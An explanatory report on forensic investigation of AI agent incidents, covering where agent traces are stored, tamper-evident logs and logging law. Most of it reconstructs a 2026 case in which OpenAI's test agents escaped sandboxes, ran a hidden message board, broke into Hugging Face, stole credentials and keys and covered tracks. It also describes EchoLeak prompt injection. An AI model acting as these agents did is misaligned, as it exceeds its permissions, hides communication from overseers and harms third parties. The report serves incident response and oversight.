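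The traces were in a hidden folder named `.openclaw` in the user's home directory, except for the temporary logs, which were in `/tmp/openclaw/`. Gruber and Hilgert sorted the traces into five "planes", which cover how an agent reasons, what it is, what it knows, how it communicates and what it did. They then checked whether the planes also fit the traces that other researchers had found in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, and in the ChatGPT mobile app, which is not an agent.

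| Plane | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text in `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` | None recovered | None on the phone |
| Identity and configuration | `openclaw.json` and its backups, persona files such as `SOUL.md`, access keys in `auth-profiles.json` | Scripts that define the agents | Settings, account details, custom instructions |
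| Knowledge and recall | `MEMORY.md`, `USER.md`, daily notes, a search index | Conversation in running memory only | Stored conversations |
| Communication | Messages in the session files, attachments in `media/inbound/` | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls in the session files, scheduled tasks in `cron/`, `subagents/runs.json` | None recovered | Almost none |

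Every trace specific to AI fitted into one of the planes. This is weak support for the taxonomy, because the categories are so broad that it's hard to imagine a trace that wouldn't fit. Gruber and Hilgert also worked from published lists and did not examine the other two systems. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist, because an investigator who finds an empty cell can ask whether the system leaves no such traces or whether nobody has looked for them. For AutoGen, both seem to be partly true.

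Some of the files reveal earlier states of the agent. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, adding "deleted" and the time. It also keeps old copies of its configuration. If there are copies from 1 and 9 March and the incident happened on 5 March, the 1 March copy is the better guide to the agent's permissions. The transcript contains any changes the agent made to its memory files with its own tools, but not changes a user made in a text editor.

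When a conversation outgrows the model's context, OpenClaw replaces part of it with a summary and marks the place in the transcript. An investigator can still read the original wording, but the model may no longer have had it after that point.

Gruber and Hilgert left out running memory and network traffic, used one operating system, and didn't test how long the traces survive. OpenClaw's code also changes quickly, so an investigator examining a later version should repeat the comparison of disk images before relying on the listed locations.

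### From a tool call to a file

Suppose that a user asks OpenClaw to back up some notes. In this invented example, the agent runs a command that copies `notes.txt` to `backup.txt`, which should leave four traces:

| Place | Trace |
|---|---|
| Session file, message from the model | A tool call with the identifier `call_17`, the tool `exec` and the command `cp notes.txt backup.txt` |
| Session file, a later message | A result for `call_17`, time 10:15:02, exit code 0, no error |
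| Temporary log | Start and end of `call_17`, with the identifier of the run |
| Disk | `backup.txt`, created at 10:15:02, with the same hash as `notes.txt` |

The shared identifier is especially useful when an agent has issued hundreds of similar commands. An exit code of 0 usually means that a command finished without an error. The investigator then looks for the copy in a disk image, to avoid changing the original machine, and compares the two files' hashes. If the hashes match, the copy exists and no later edit has left the two files different.

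If `backup.txt` is missing, someone may have deleted it later, or the transcript entry may be false. A file with no matching tool call could have come from the user or another program. The temporary log would help decide between these explanations, but it may be gone after a day.

A second request for a backup might leave different traces, as the repeated reminder requests did. According to Gruber and Hilgert, this is because the model picks its words partly by chance, the harness may assemble a slightly different context, and outside services may reply differently. An investigator should therefore copy every place where an action could have left a trace. If there is no scheduled job, for example, someone may still have asked for a reminder.

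### What remains when nobody kept a log

Without a log, investigators may find little evidence, as *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) shows. The researchers ran AutoGen on a Windows virtual machine with two agents, one standing in for the user and one solving the task. The three tasks were to write a program that counts prime numbers, draft an advertising email for car insurance, and give examples of code that might crash a program. The researchers recorded the machine's network traffic, and after three messages between the agents they closed AutoGen and saved the machine's disk and memory.

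Walker and colleagues could tell from the disk that someone had installed AutoGen, and when. The network traffic was encrypted, so it showed connections to OpenAI's servers but not what the agents had sent. Memory contained replies from the model after some tasks but not others. The researchers could often establish that the machine had run AutoGen, but they had difficulty linking a particular text to it and couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an agent had written a given prompt.

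They may have made matters worse by forcing the program to quit before they saved the memory, because Windows may have reused some of the program's memory in between. An earlier version of AutoGen could log its activity, but the developers had dropped that function by the time of the study.

An invocation log, which records each request to a model and its reply, would have filled much of the gap. Chernyshev, Baig and Doss (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis*, propose that developers build such logs into their applications before anything goes wrong. They also tested whether 13 language models could help analyse the logs after "prompt-to-SQL" attacks, in which an attacker words a message so that the model writes a harmful database query. Some could, depending on how much text the model could take in and on its temperature, a setting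 that controls how random its word choices are.

Chernyshev's *When AI Investigates AI* summarises a larger study in which the team tested 12 models on 1,046 simulated attack scenarios. The best-known result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, captured 86% of the important details, such as those that would go into a timeline. When the researchers accepted only high-confidence verdicts, fewer of the alarms were false, but the models missed more attacks. Today's models would probably do better, but the trade-off remains. An investigator who lets a model sort the logs should keep all of them, including those the model judged harmless.

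Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own hardware to analyse the intrusion. When investigators use a model this way, its work also becomes evidence. Losey recommends preserving such a model's configuration, the data it reviewed and the conclusions people drew from its work.

### What investigators need from developers

Even complete logs may not explain an incident. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to three sources. System factors are flaws in how developers trained or built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools or the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out a choice. They use "cognitive" for faults visible in an agent's behaviour and don't assume that it thinks like a person.

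To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from what a developer should keep in case investigators ask:

- **Activity logs:** The report can contain a redacted version. The developer keeps every input and output of the model and of the other components, with times and identifiers.
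- **System:** The report names the exact version of the model and system, along with settings such as temperature. The developer keeps records of how each version was changed, and may have to give investigators access to the model itself.
- **Tools:** The report says what each tool could do. The developer keeps the agent's requests, the replies and errors, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before and after.

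Some of this information isn't in any activity log. For example, screenshots of an agent's current web browser session may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. What Microsoft published doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. The reasoning text and intermediate prompts might settle the question. Ezell and colleagues had no access to them, so they could show what was missing but not that the proposed records would have been enough.

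A tool provider's logs can supplement those of the agent's deployer. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's effects.

### Logs that an agent cannot quietly rewrite

The log should be on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones. Keeping the software that records the calls out of the agent's reach also helps. The Toronto worm could rewrite its own logging code, which would have made later entries unreliable even in a well-protected log.

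Developers can also make changes detectable by chaining the entries. A hash function gives each entry a number, here called a link, computed from the entry and the previous link. A toy version that can be checked by hand multiplies the previous link by 3, adds the positions of the entry's letters in the alphabet, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and "read" has the value 18 + 5 + 1 + 4 = 28.

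| Entry | Calculation | Link | Link if "copy" becomes "list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 3 × 0 + 28 = 28 | 28 | 28 |
| copy | 3 × 28 + 59 = 143 | 43 | 44 |
| stop | 3 × 43 + 70 = 199 | 99 | 02 |

If an agent changes only the word "copy" to "list", the stored link of 43 no longer matches. If it corrects that link to 44, the next one is wrong. An agent that controls the whole file can recalculate every later link, so the system has to send the latest link to another machine at short intervals. An investigator who finds 99 on that machine and 02 for the same link in the file knows that someone has rewritten the log. This does not protect entries added since the last transfer.

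In the toy version, an agent could replace "copy" with another word worth 59. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute. But even a perfect chain shows only that an entry hasn't changed since it was written, not that it was true.

The log should also identify the exact model version and contain the full instructions. A model's public name may refer to different versions over time, and an operator may edit a prompt without keeping the old text. The log should include tool descriptions too, because the model reads them before choosing a tool. OpenClaw may store a list of the available tools but not the full descriptions it sent to the model.

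Differences between machines' clocks are easy to overlook, and they can make events appear in the wrong order. For example, a transcript might show a command at 14:00:07, while a firewall log shows the resulting connection at 14:00:03. If the agent's clock was five seconds fast, the command actually ran at 14:00:02, a second before the connection. Machines should therefore synchronise their clocks with a common source, and an investigator should note any remaining difference when copying the logs.

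### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory, but its logging rules don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, AI systems the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. *Record Keeping*, a guide to the Act, gives the same minimum for organisations that use high-risk systems.

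These duties would have taken effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

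The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. As Ezell and colleagues note, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. That duty gives them a reason to keep records, but it doesn't require them to store every agent's transcripts for six months. The postponed rules for high-risk systems won't cover every agent either, because high-risk status depends largely on what a system is for. A general coding assistant may fall outside those rules even if it can break into computers.

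### How much to keep

A full transcript may contain private messages, medical details or passwords that the agent came across. Storing more transcripts means a break-in can expose more of this data. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions the option of logging only actions above a set level of significance. That protects privacy, but the developer has to decide in advance what is significant, and an agent that improvises may do harm through a series of steps that each look trivial.

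Storage is probably the smaller part of the cost. If a company runs an agent a million times a day and each transcript is one megabyte, it needs 30 terabytes to keep transcripts for 30 days and about 180 to keep them for six months, which a company of that size can afford. Searching the records can cost far more. According to Losey, OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved more than seven billion logs and millions of hours of GPU time.

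Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They suggest a longer initial period when an agent, for example, handles purchases or reads material about weapons. This seems a sensible compromise, but it depends on someone noticing the incident before the period ends.

The OpenAI case suggests that 30 days is too short a time to keep records from agents with access to sensitive systems. One agent left its first note for another in May 2026, and the outage that led OpenAI to clear the message board came on 4 July. Automatic deletion after 30 days would have erased the May records by the end of June, while a six-month limit would have left ample time. For an ordinary assistant without such access, the harm to users' privacy from keeping transcripts longer could easily outweigh the small chance that an investigator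 will need them.

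## Reconstructing where the agent went and how it stayed

Once the records are safe, the investigator should check that the agent moved at all before tracing its route, because an agent that seems to be in two places may never have left its own machine.

### An agent on a sleeping laptop

On the evening of 14 February 2026, the owner of two AI agents, AeonByte and Síofra, closed the lid of the laptop they ran on. About 15 minutes later he sent AeonByte a message on Discord, and it answered within seven seconds. A sleeping laptop can't answer messages, so he wondered whether the agent had copied itself to another machine. FootGun recounts in *The Forensics* how the question was settled by what the laptop's logs showed.

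The laptop had not stayed asleep. Its wireless hardware kept triggering DarkWake, a state in which a Mac briefly turns on its processor and network connection but leaves the screen dark. The power log, set beside the times of the messages, explained both AeonByte's answer and Síofra's silence:

| Time | Laptop | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 19:17:18 | Wakes | |
| 19:17:47 | Awake | The owner writes to AeonByte |
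| 19:17:54 | Awake | AeonByte answers |
| 19:18:03 | Goes to sleep | |
| 19:18:56 | Goes to sleep again after a short wake | |
| 19:19:07 | Asleep | The owner writes to Síofra and gets no answer |
| 19:20:55 | Wakes | |

The log of the software connecting the agents to Discord supported this explanation. AeonByte's answer came from the same running process as before and from the laptop's usual internet address.

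These records are good evidence that the original AeonByte sent the answer, but they would not reveal a second copy that sent no messages. FootGun found no network traffic suggesting one. This is one practitioner's story, and its narrator writes as a colleague of the two agents. Still, the checks took little effort and are worth making before anyone searches other machines for a copy. The checks would have been easier if every message had included the machine's name and process number, as FootGun now recommends.

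### Linking one machine to the next

If the agent did reach other machines, the investigator puts all the records on one clock. This means correcting clocks that run fast or slow and converting time zones. In FootGun's case, the laptop's log used Pacific time and Discord's timestamps used UTC. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach advises developers to record model actions, tool calls, logins and network events on one clock from the start.

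The investigator then lists what happened on each machine and looks for anything that appears in more than one list, such as a credential, an address or a file. Here is an invented example with four machines:

| Machine | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | A new login key appears in a file |
| B | 10:07 | Someone logs in with that key from A's address |
| C | 10:12 | Someone logs in with that key from B's address |
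| D | 09:50 | A script appears that is identical to one that appears on B at 10:08 |

From these lists the investigator can draw a graph in which each machine or account is a point and each link is an arrow. Arrows run from A to B and from B to C. D had the script 18 minutes before B, so it can't have got it from B. The script may have gone from D to B, or both machines may have downloaded it from somewhere else. The investigator should not draw an arrow between D and B until another record shows which happened.

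If each clock may be wrong by up to three minutes, we can be sure which of two events came first only if their timestamps are more than six minutes apart. The logins on B and C are five minutes apart, so the direction of the arrow between them depends on the address.

Each arrow should carry its date and the records that support it, so that a reader can reject one arrow without rejecting the whole graph. It should also state whether a copy of the agent, control of a machine, or a method passed along it. Two unrelated intruders may use the same password if it leaked on the internet, whereas a key that the intruder created during the attack is much stronger evidence of a link. Dubach labels claims as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, and the same labels work for arrows.

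### OpenAI's agents from May to July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and the systems of several companies. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and all times are in UTC.

The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They installed software from a shared package server running a program called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on the server asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and forbidden internet access.

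*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison adds that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June. This model later drove most of the intrusion.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server and created two administrator accounts. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

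Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and add-ons that could run commands on the server. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On 9 July, they took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. They also used a leaked password to start storing files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

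The agents took internal credentials from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines that software manages together). They then downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July, they broke into OpenAI's package server again and stole the key it used to sign administrators' passes. Hugging Face cut off their access that day.

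Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had three chances to notice what was happening before its agents reached Hugging Face. It doesn't report that anyone acted on the observation of 26 May. In June, the responders understood a good deal but let the test continue. In July, they repaired the server, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

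This explanation is plausible, but the company had the information about a week before the outage, because the responders had identified the message board after the alert of 27 June. The failure was apparently that its leaders didn't receive this information or didn't see why it mattered. All three warnings also concerned the same package server. On a graph of the kind described above, the server would have stood out because the arrows met there, although this is much easier to see now than it was in June.

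OpenAI also estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which software reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. More alerts would not have been enough, since people did receive the June alert and let the test run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which seems more relevant to that mistake.

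Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*, Hugging Face's security tools combined several ambiguous signals into one coherent warning but didn't raise its priority, so nobody on call got a message.

### What Hugging Face recovered without transcripts

The transcripts were on OpenAI's systems, so Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from what the agents had left elsewhere. It published the reconstruction on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The main source was a set of the agents' own logs, which staff retrieved from the application on Modal while trying to stop the intrusion. According to the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), staff matched these logs to individual commands and then compared them with the logs of Hugging Face's own platform. The comparison matters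 because the agents had administrator rights on the application and could have altered the logs there.

Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed it, encrypted it and split it into pieces. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the encryption. The company first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

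The animated replay of the attack by Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the totals for each day:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up the outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through the clusters |
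| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data and covering tracks |

The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The distribution over the days is probably about right, because traffic on OpenAI's message board, which Hugging Face had never seen, also peaked on 11 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so the total indicates how much the agents tried to do rather than how much damage they did.

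Hugging Face suspected an AI agent well before OpenAI came forward. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, cites many thousands of actions, a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, a control channel that kept moving between public websites, and attacker software that looked like a harness for security research. The first three clues could also fit a human attacker with good scripts, which can run thousands of commands and change servers automatically, but the harness points more specifically to an AI agent. Hugging Face was right that it was an agent, but still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

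Hugging Face's timeline disagrees with OpenAI's. Hugging Face recovered a command that ran with administrator rights on the Modal application at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's earliest record of any command there is from 08:30, and its first confirmed administrator access is from 11:34. Missing records are a more likely explanation than a wrong clock, so each company's "first" command may only be the earliest one that survived. A clock error of four and a half hours would have shifted later events too. Both companies appear to describe the theft of the same powerful cluster credential on 11 July. Hugging Face has the agents using it at 22:43, and OpenAI has them reading it shortly before midnight. Shifting Hugging Face's event by four and a half hours would move it past 03:00 the next morning, more than three hours after OpenAI's. An investigator who merges the timelines can therefore conclude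 that the agents controlled the application by 04:01, but not that they took control at that time.

### How two investigations became one

On 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. The company traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37. Nobody had yet connected the activity to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July from the Hugging Face credentials mentioned earlier, which OpenAI had found among files it had preserved from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It reported that it had also come across the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

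The credentials alone would not have proved much. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where anybody could have found them, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether these two were among them. The Organization 1 account was weak evidence for a similar reason, because its password had also leaked. An outsider would have had much less reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network. The three matches together have no obvious innocent explanation, and each company later found many more links.

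Neither company could have made the connection from its own records. Hugging Face had seen the hostname and the account but didn't know what was happening inside OpenAI, while OpenAI had seen its server misused but didn't know that any of the traffic had led to a break-in elsewhere. OpenAI might have made the connection on 17 July if it had sent Hugging Face a list of suspicious accounts and addresses, but it was not yet looking for an intruder of its own.

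Outside analysts later used shared files to link Hugging Face accounts. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes a script in one account that sent its results to another account's dataset, which links the two regardless of their names. The analysts also found a second group of accounts whose scripts worked differently, but couldn't tell whether different agents had used them or the same attackers had changed their methods over time. A graph of the accounts should show the two groups separately until someone finds a record that links them.

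### The graph of the incident

The main links in the incident look like this:

| Link | What passed along it | Evidence | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent through the package server, from 12 May | Methods, credentials | Messages stored on the server | OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues examined messages from July |
| Package server to the application on Modal, 9 July | Control | Instructions on the board, then commands in the application's logs | OpenAI and Hugging Face, with different times |
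| Application on Modal to Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Control | Commands that match Hugging Face's platform logs | Both companies |
| Hugging Face's servers to its clusters, 11 to 12 July | Control | Use of stolen service credentials | Both companies |
| Hugging Face to the Organization 1 account, by 13 July | Stolen credentials | Files in the account, credentials that Hugging Face had replaced | Both companies |
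| Organization 1 account to the package server, 13 July | Control | A file in the account that the server fetched | OpenAI |
| Package server to agents running another model, 19 July | Methods, a stolen key | Material left on the server | OpenAI |

The links that both companies can support are the most reliable. Only OpenAI can support the last link, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine the events of 19 July.

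On 26 May, agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's website. The graph has no arrow from this incident to the July break-in, because the agents were working on an unrelated task and OpenAI found no evidence connecting the two. The incidents did involve the same company, victim and type of credential. Such similarities are a reason to look for a link, and an investigator who looks and finds none should note that on the graph.

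The points in the diagram need to be labelled as carefully as the arrows. Early reports suggested that the agents had hacked Modal, but Hugging Face then clarified that they had only taken over a customer's application running on Modal, and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. A point labelled "Modal" would have led investigators to search the wrong systems and might have alarmed Modal's other customers.

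### Which kind of spread it was

The agents spread in two of the three senses. They gained control of other machines, including both the application on Modal and Hugging Face's clusters, and ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also passed methods to one another. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

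Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reports that the agents copied themselves. The model kept running on OpenAI's computers while its agents sent commands to machines elsewhere. On Hugging Face's workers, the agents left a short script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results. The script was fixed and contained no model, so it couldn't have planned anything once the agents stopped sending commands. Hugging Face's statement that the control channel migrated by itself refers to the places where commands and results were stored, not to the agent.

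There is also no report of the agents copying model weights. OpenAI moved the main model's weights to restricted storage in late July, which kept its own staff from running the model but doesn't imply that a copy had left the company. OpenAI's report doesn't describe a specific search for such a copy, so the conclusion that none left rests on the absence of any sign of one. Because a large model's weights are very large files, a transfer to an outside machine would probably have stood out in the network logs.

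A search of Hugging Face's machines for a copy of an agent would have found only scripts. Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access to its machines, but only OpenAI could stop the agents from running.

### Staying without leaving a program behind

The agents persisted partly by methods that investigators know from ordinary malware. On OpenAI's package server, the agents created administrator accounts and installed add-ons. At Hugging Face, they built a set of self-restarting processes across eleven machines. Responders can remove all of these once they find them.

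When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, it removed the shared credential that agents had used to write notes on their message board and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator rights. This seemed to work at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed later that day. But within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way to the internet. They also set up a new message board, writing their messages as folder names because they could no longer store them in files.

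New agents rebuilt the board in a situation much like the old one; no program had survived the clean-up to do it. OpenAI notes that the new agents ran a model whose training had overlapped with the first board, and that sharing data without permission had become more common during one of its training runs. Training may have taught the model to look for such a channel. If so, the tendency was in the weights, and cleaning up a server could not have removed it.

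Access can outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents in a new test, running a different model, found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server's storage that anyone on the network could read. It included an encrypted copy of the server's signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for making administrator passes. The new agents used these to make a valid pass. The earlier agents hadn't needed to keep a program running, because anyone with the key could make a new pass at any time.

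The board of 8 July returned after a clean-up that had removed the agents' means of communication but not their ability to find another. On 19 July, however, OpenAI had not done a clean-up since the key was stolen six days earlier, because it didn't yet know about the theft. The access had lasted beyond the end of a run, but OpenAI hadn't tried to remove it. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive agent societies, each rising from the remains of the one before. That fits the third group well, since it used files left by the second. For the second group, OpenAI describes a new method and a model trained during the earlier period, but no leftover files.

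### When a clean-up is complete

After an ordinary infection, responders can often check for the malware's files and processes and declare the machine clean if they find none. Neither of these returns required a file that such a check would have recognised as malware.

A better check is to go through the graph and, for each point the agents reached, list every credential they could have read there, whether or not anyone saw them use it. These lists can be long. At Hugging Face, a single object that the agents accessed contained 136 keys, according to Dubach. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets in the hours between the first alert and the decision to stop the test. Responders should replace signing keys first, because anyone who has them can make new passes even after the administrator accounts are deleted.

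Leftover copies are harder to track down. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. Outside analysts later found exposed keys in public datasets on its website, including a dataset belonging to one of its official accounts. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reports that the agents had also hidden pieces of code in a very large number of shortened web links. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other items from these links, which had been public for over two months. Hugging Face hadn't known about the list of links, but said that the contents duplicated material it already had and that it had revoked the keys in July.

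Hugging Face's clean-up therefore left many traces behind but apparently no working access. That is better than removing the traces but missing a valid key, because a single forgotten copy can undo the rest of the clean-up. Old keys that no longer work are harmless, but other leftover material can help a later agent because it may contain working methods or a description of the internal network. On 19 July, the agents reused code as well as a key.

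Responders also need to test whether agents can still do what they did before by any route. Testing only the old route may give the same false reassurance as the three failed connections on 6 July. For a message board, responders need to check whether two agents can still write to and read from any shared location. OpenAI eventually went much further than its first repair. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created, and then removed the package server from the agents' environment.

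The agents also have to stop, and that can be difficult to confirm. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the intrusion had ended. On 29 July, the company found another version from that family still in use and shut it down.

Investigators can seldom prove that nothing remains on a network, so calling it clean usually overstates the evidence. A more accurate report lists which machines and storage the responders searched, which credentials they replaced and when, and which routes they tested. If someone later finds another cache or list of links, readers can use that record to tell whether the case needs to be reopened.

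## Reading the transcripts and checking whether they are true

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack without the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had them, and on 29 July 2026 it agreed to let three outside researchers read some and publish their findings. Transcripts can show things that network logs can't, such as which agent first had an idea and how the others learned of it. But there were far too many for three people to read, and some of the entries were false.

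### Three visits to OpenAI

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had seven agreed questions to answer. Over three visits, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and interviewed nine of the company's researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and work out what was missing from it.

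On the first visit, Wijk and colleagues received about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. On the second visit, the team tested how complete this collection was by drawing 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for their writers' transcripts. The team found transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, found transcripts for a quarter of them, and estimated that the collection covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

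A report based on those transcripts alone would have missed most of what happened. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts, all from test runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300. The simpler rule also lets an investigator say which agents are left out, namely those that never touched this board.

### From entries to messages

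OpenAI's copy of the board contained about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with the same two letters, and filtering for these left 1.2 million. The team and an OpenAI researcher looked at the entries they had filtered out and found no deliberate messages.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were file fragments, because an agent had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share it. The team's software matched 1,048,169 entries to 5,855 files, an average of 179 entries per file. There were also about 63,000 ordinary messages, and probably a few thousand more among the entries that the software couldn't classify. Counting each file once gives the total of "over 70,000" messages and files. Files were about 8% of that total, although their fragments made up 87% of the entries.

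### Finding out who wrote a message

Many messages named their sender, but an agent could choose any name. Nineteen agents published cryptographic keys on 13 July and signed 429 messages by the end of the day. A valid signature shows that the writer had the matching key, which is better evidence than a name. For the other messages, the team had to find the tool call that created each one.

Tracing a message also helps an investigator understand it. The messages were short strings of capitals and abbreviations, and the transcripts show what the writer was working on at the time. The team at first believed "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a large project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

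To test the larger collection, the team drew another 100 messages and told an AI agent to search every transcript for the point at which each message was written. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six it found the agent but not the action, mostly because the message came after the transcript broke off or during a stretch that was lost when the system reset the agent's container. It could not find the writer of the last message at all. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so it probably counts one message twice.)

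### What a sample of 100 can show

Suppose a share *p* of all messages came from agents missing from the collection. A randomly drawn message then has a known writer with probability 1 − *p*, and all 100 do with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

| Share really missing | Chance that none of 100 is missing | Chance that at most one of 100 is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 74% |
| 2% | 13% | 40% |
| 3% | 5% | 19% |
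| 4.7% | 0.8% | 5% |

If the team had found every writer in the sample, it could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of all writers were missing. Had a larger share been missing, there would have been less than a 5% chance of finding every writer in the sample. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

The team could not find the writer of one of the 100 sampled messages, which raises the upper limit on the share of messages with missing writers to about 4.7%. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written "well over 95%" of the messages. The best estimate from the sample is 99%, but the sample alone only just rules out a figure below 95%. The transcripts are less complete. They lacked the exact action for seven of the 100 messages, so the true share of missing actions could be as high as 13%. The team estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the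 agents' activity on the board.

These limits account only for random sampling error. The sample could not include agents that read the board but wrote nothing, and it was much more likely to include an agent that wrote constantly than one that wrote once. The sample also came from a single board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package server, but the agents exchanged some files elsewhere.

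### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts contained approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available, so the team estimated them from points where an agent had seen the time, for example by checking the computer's date.

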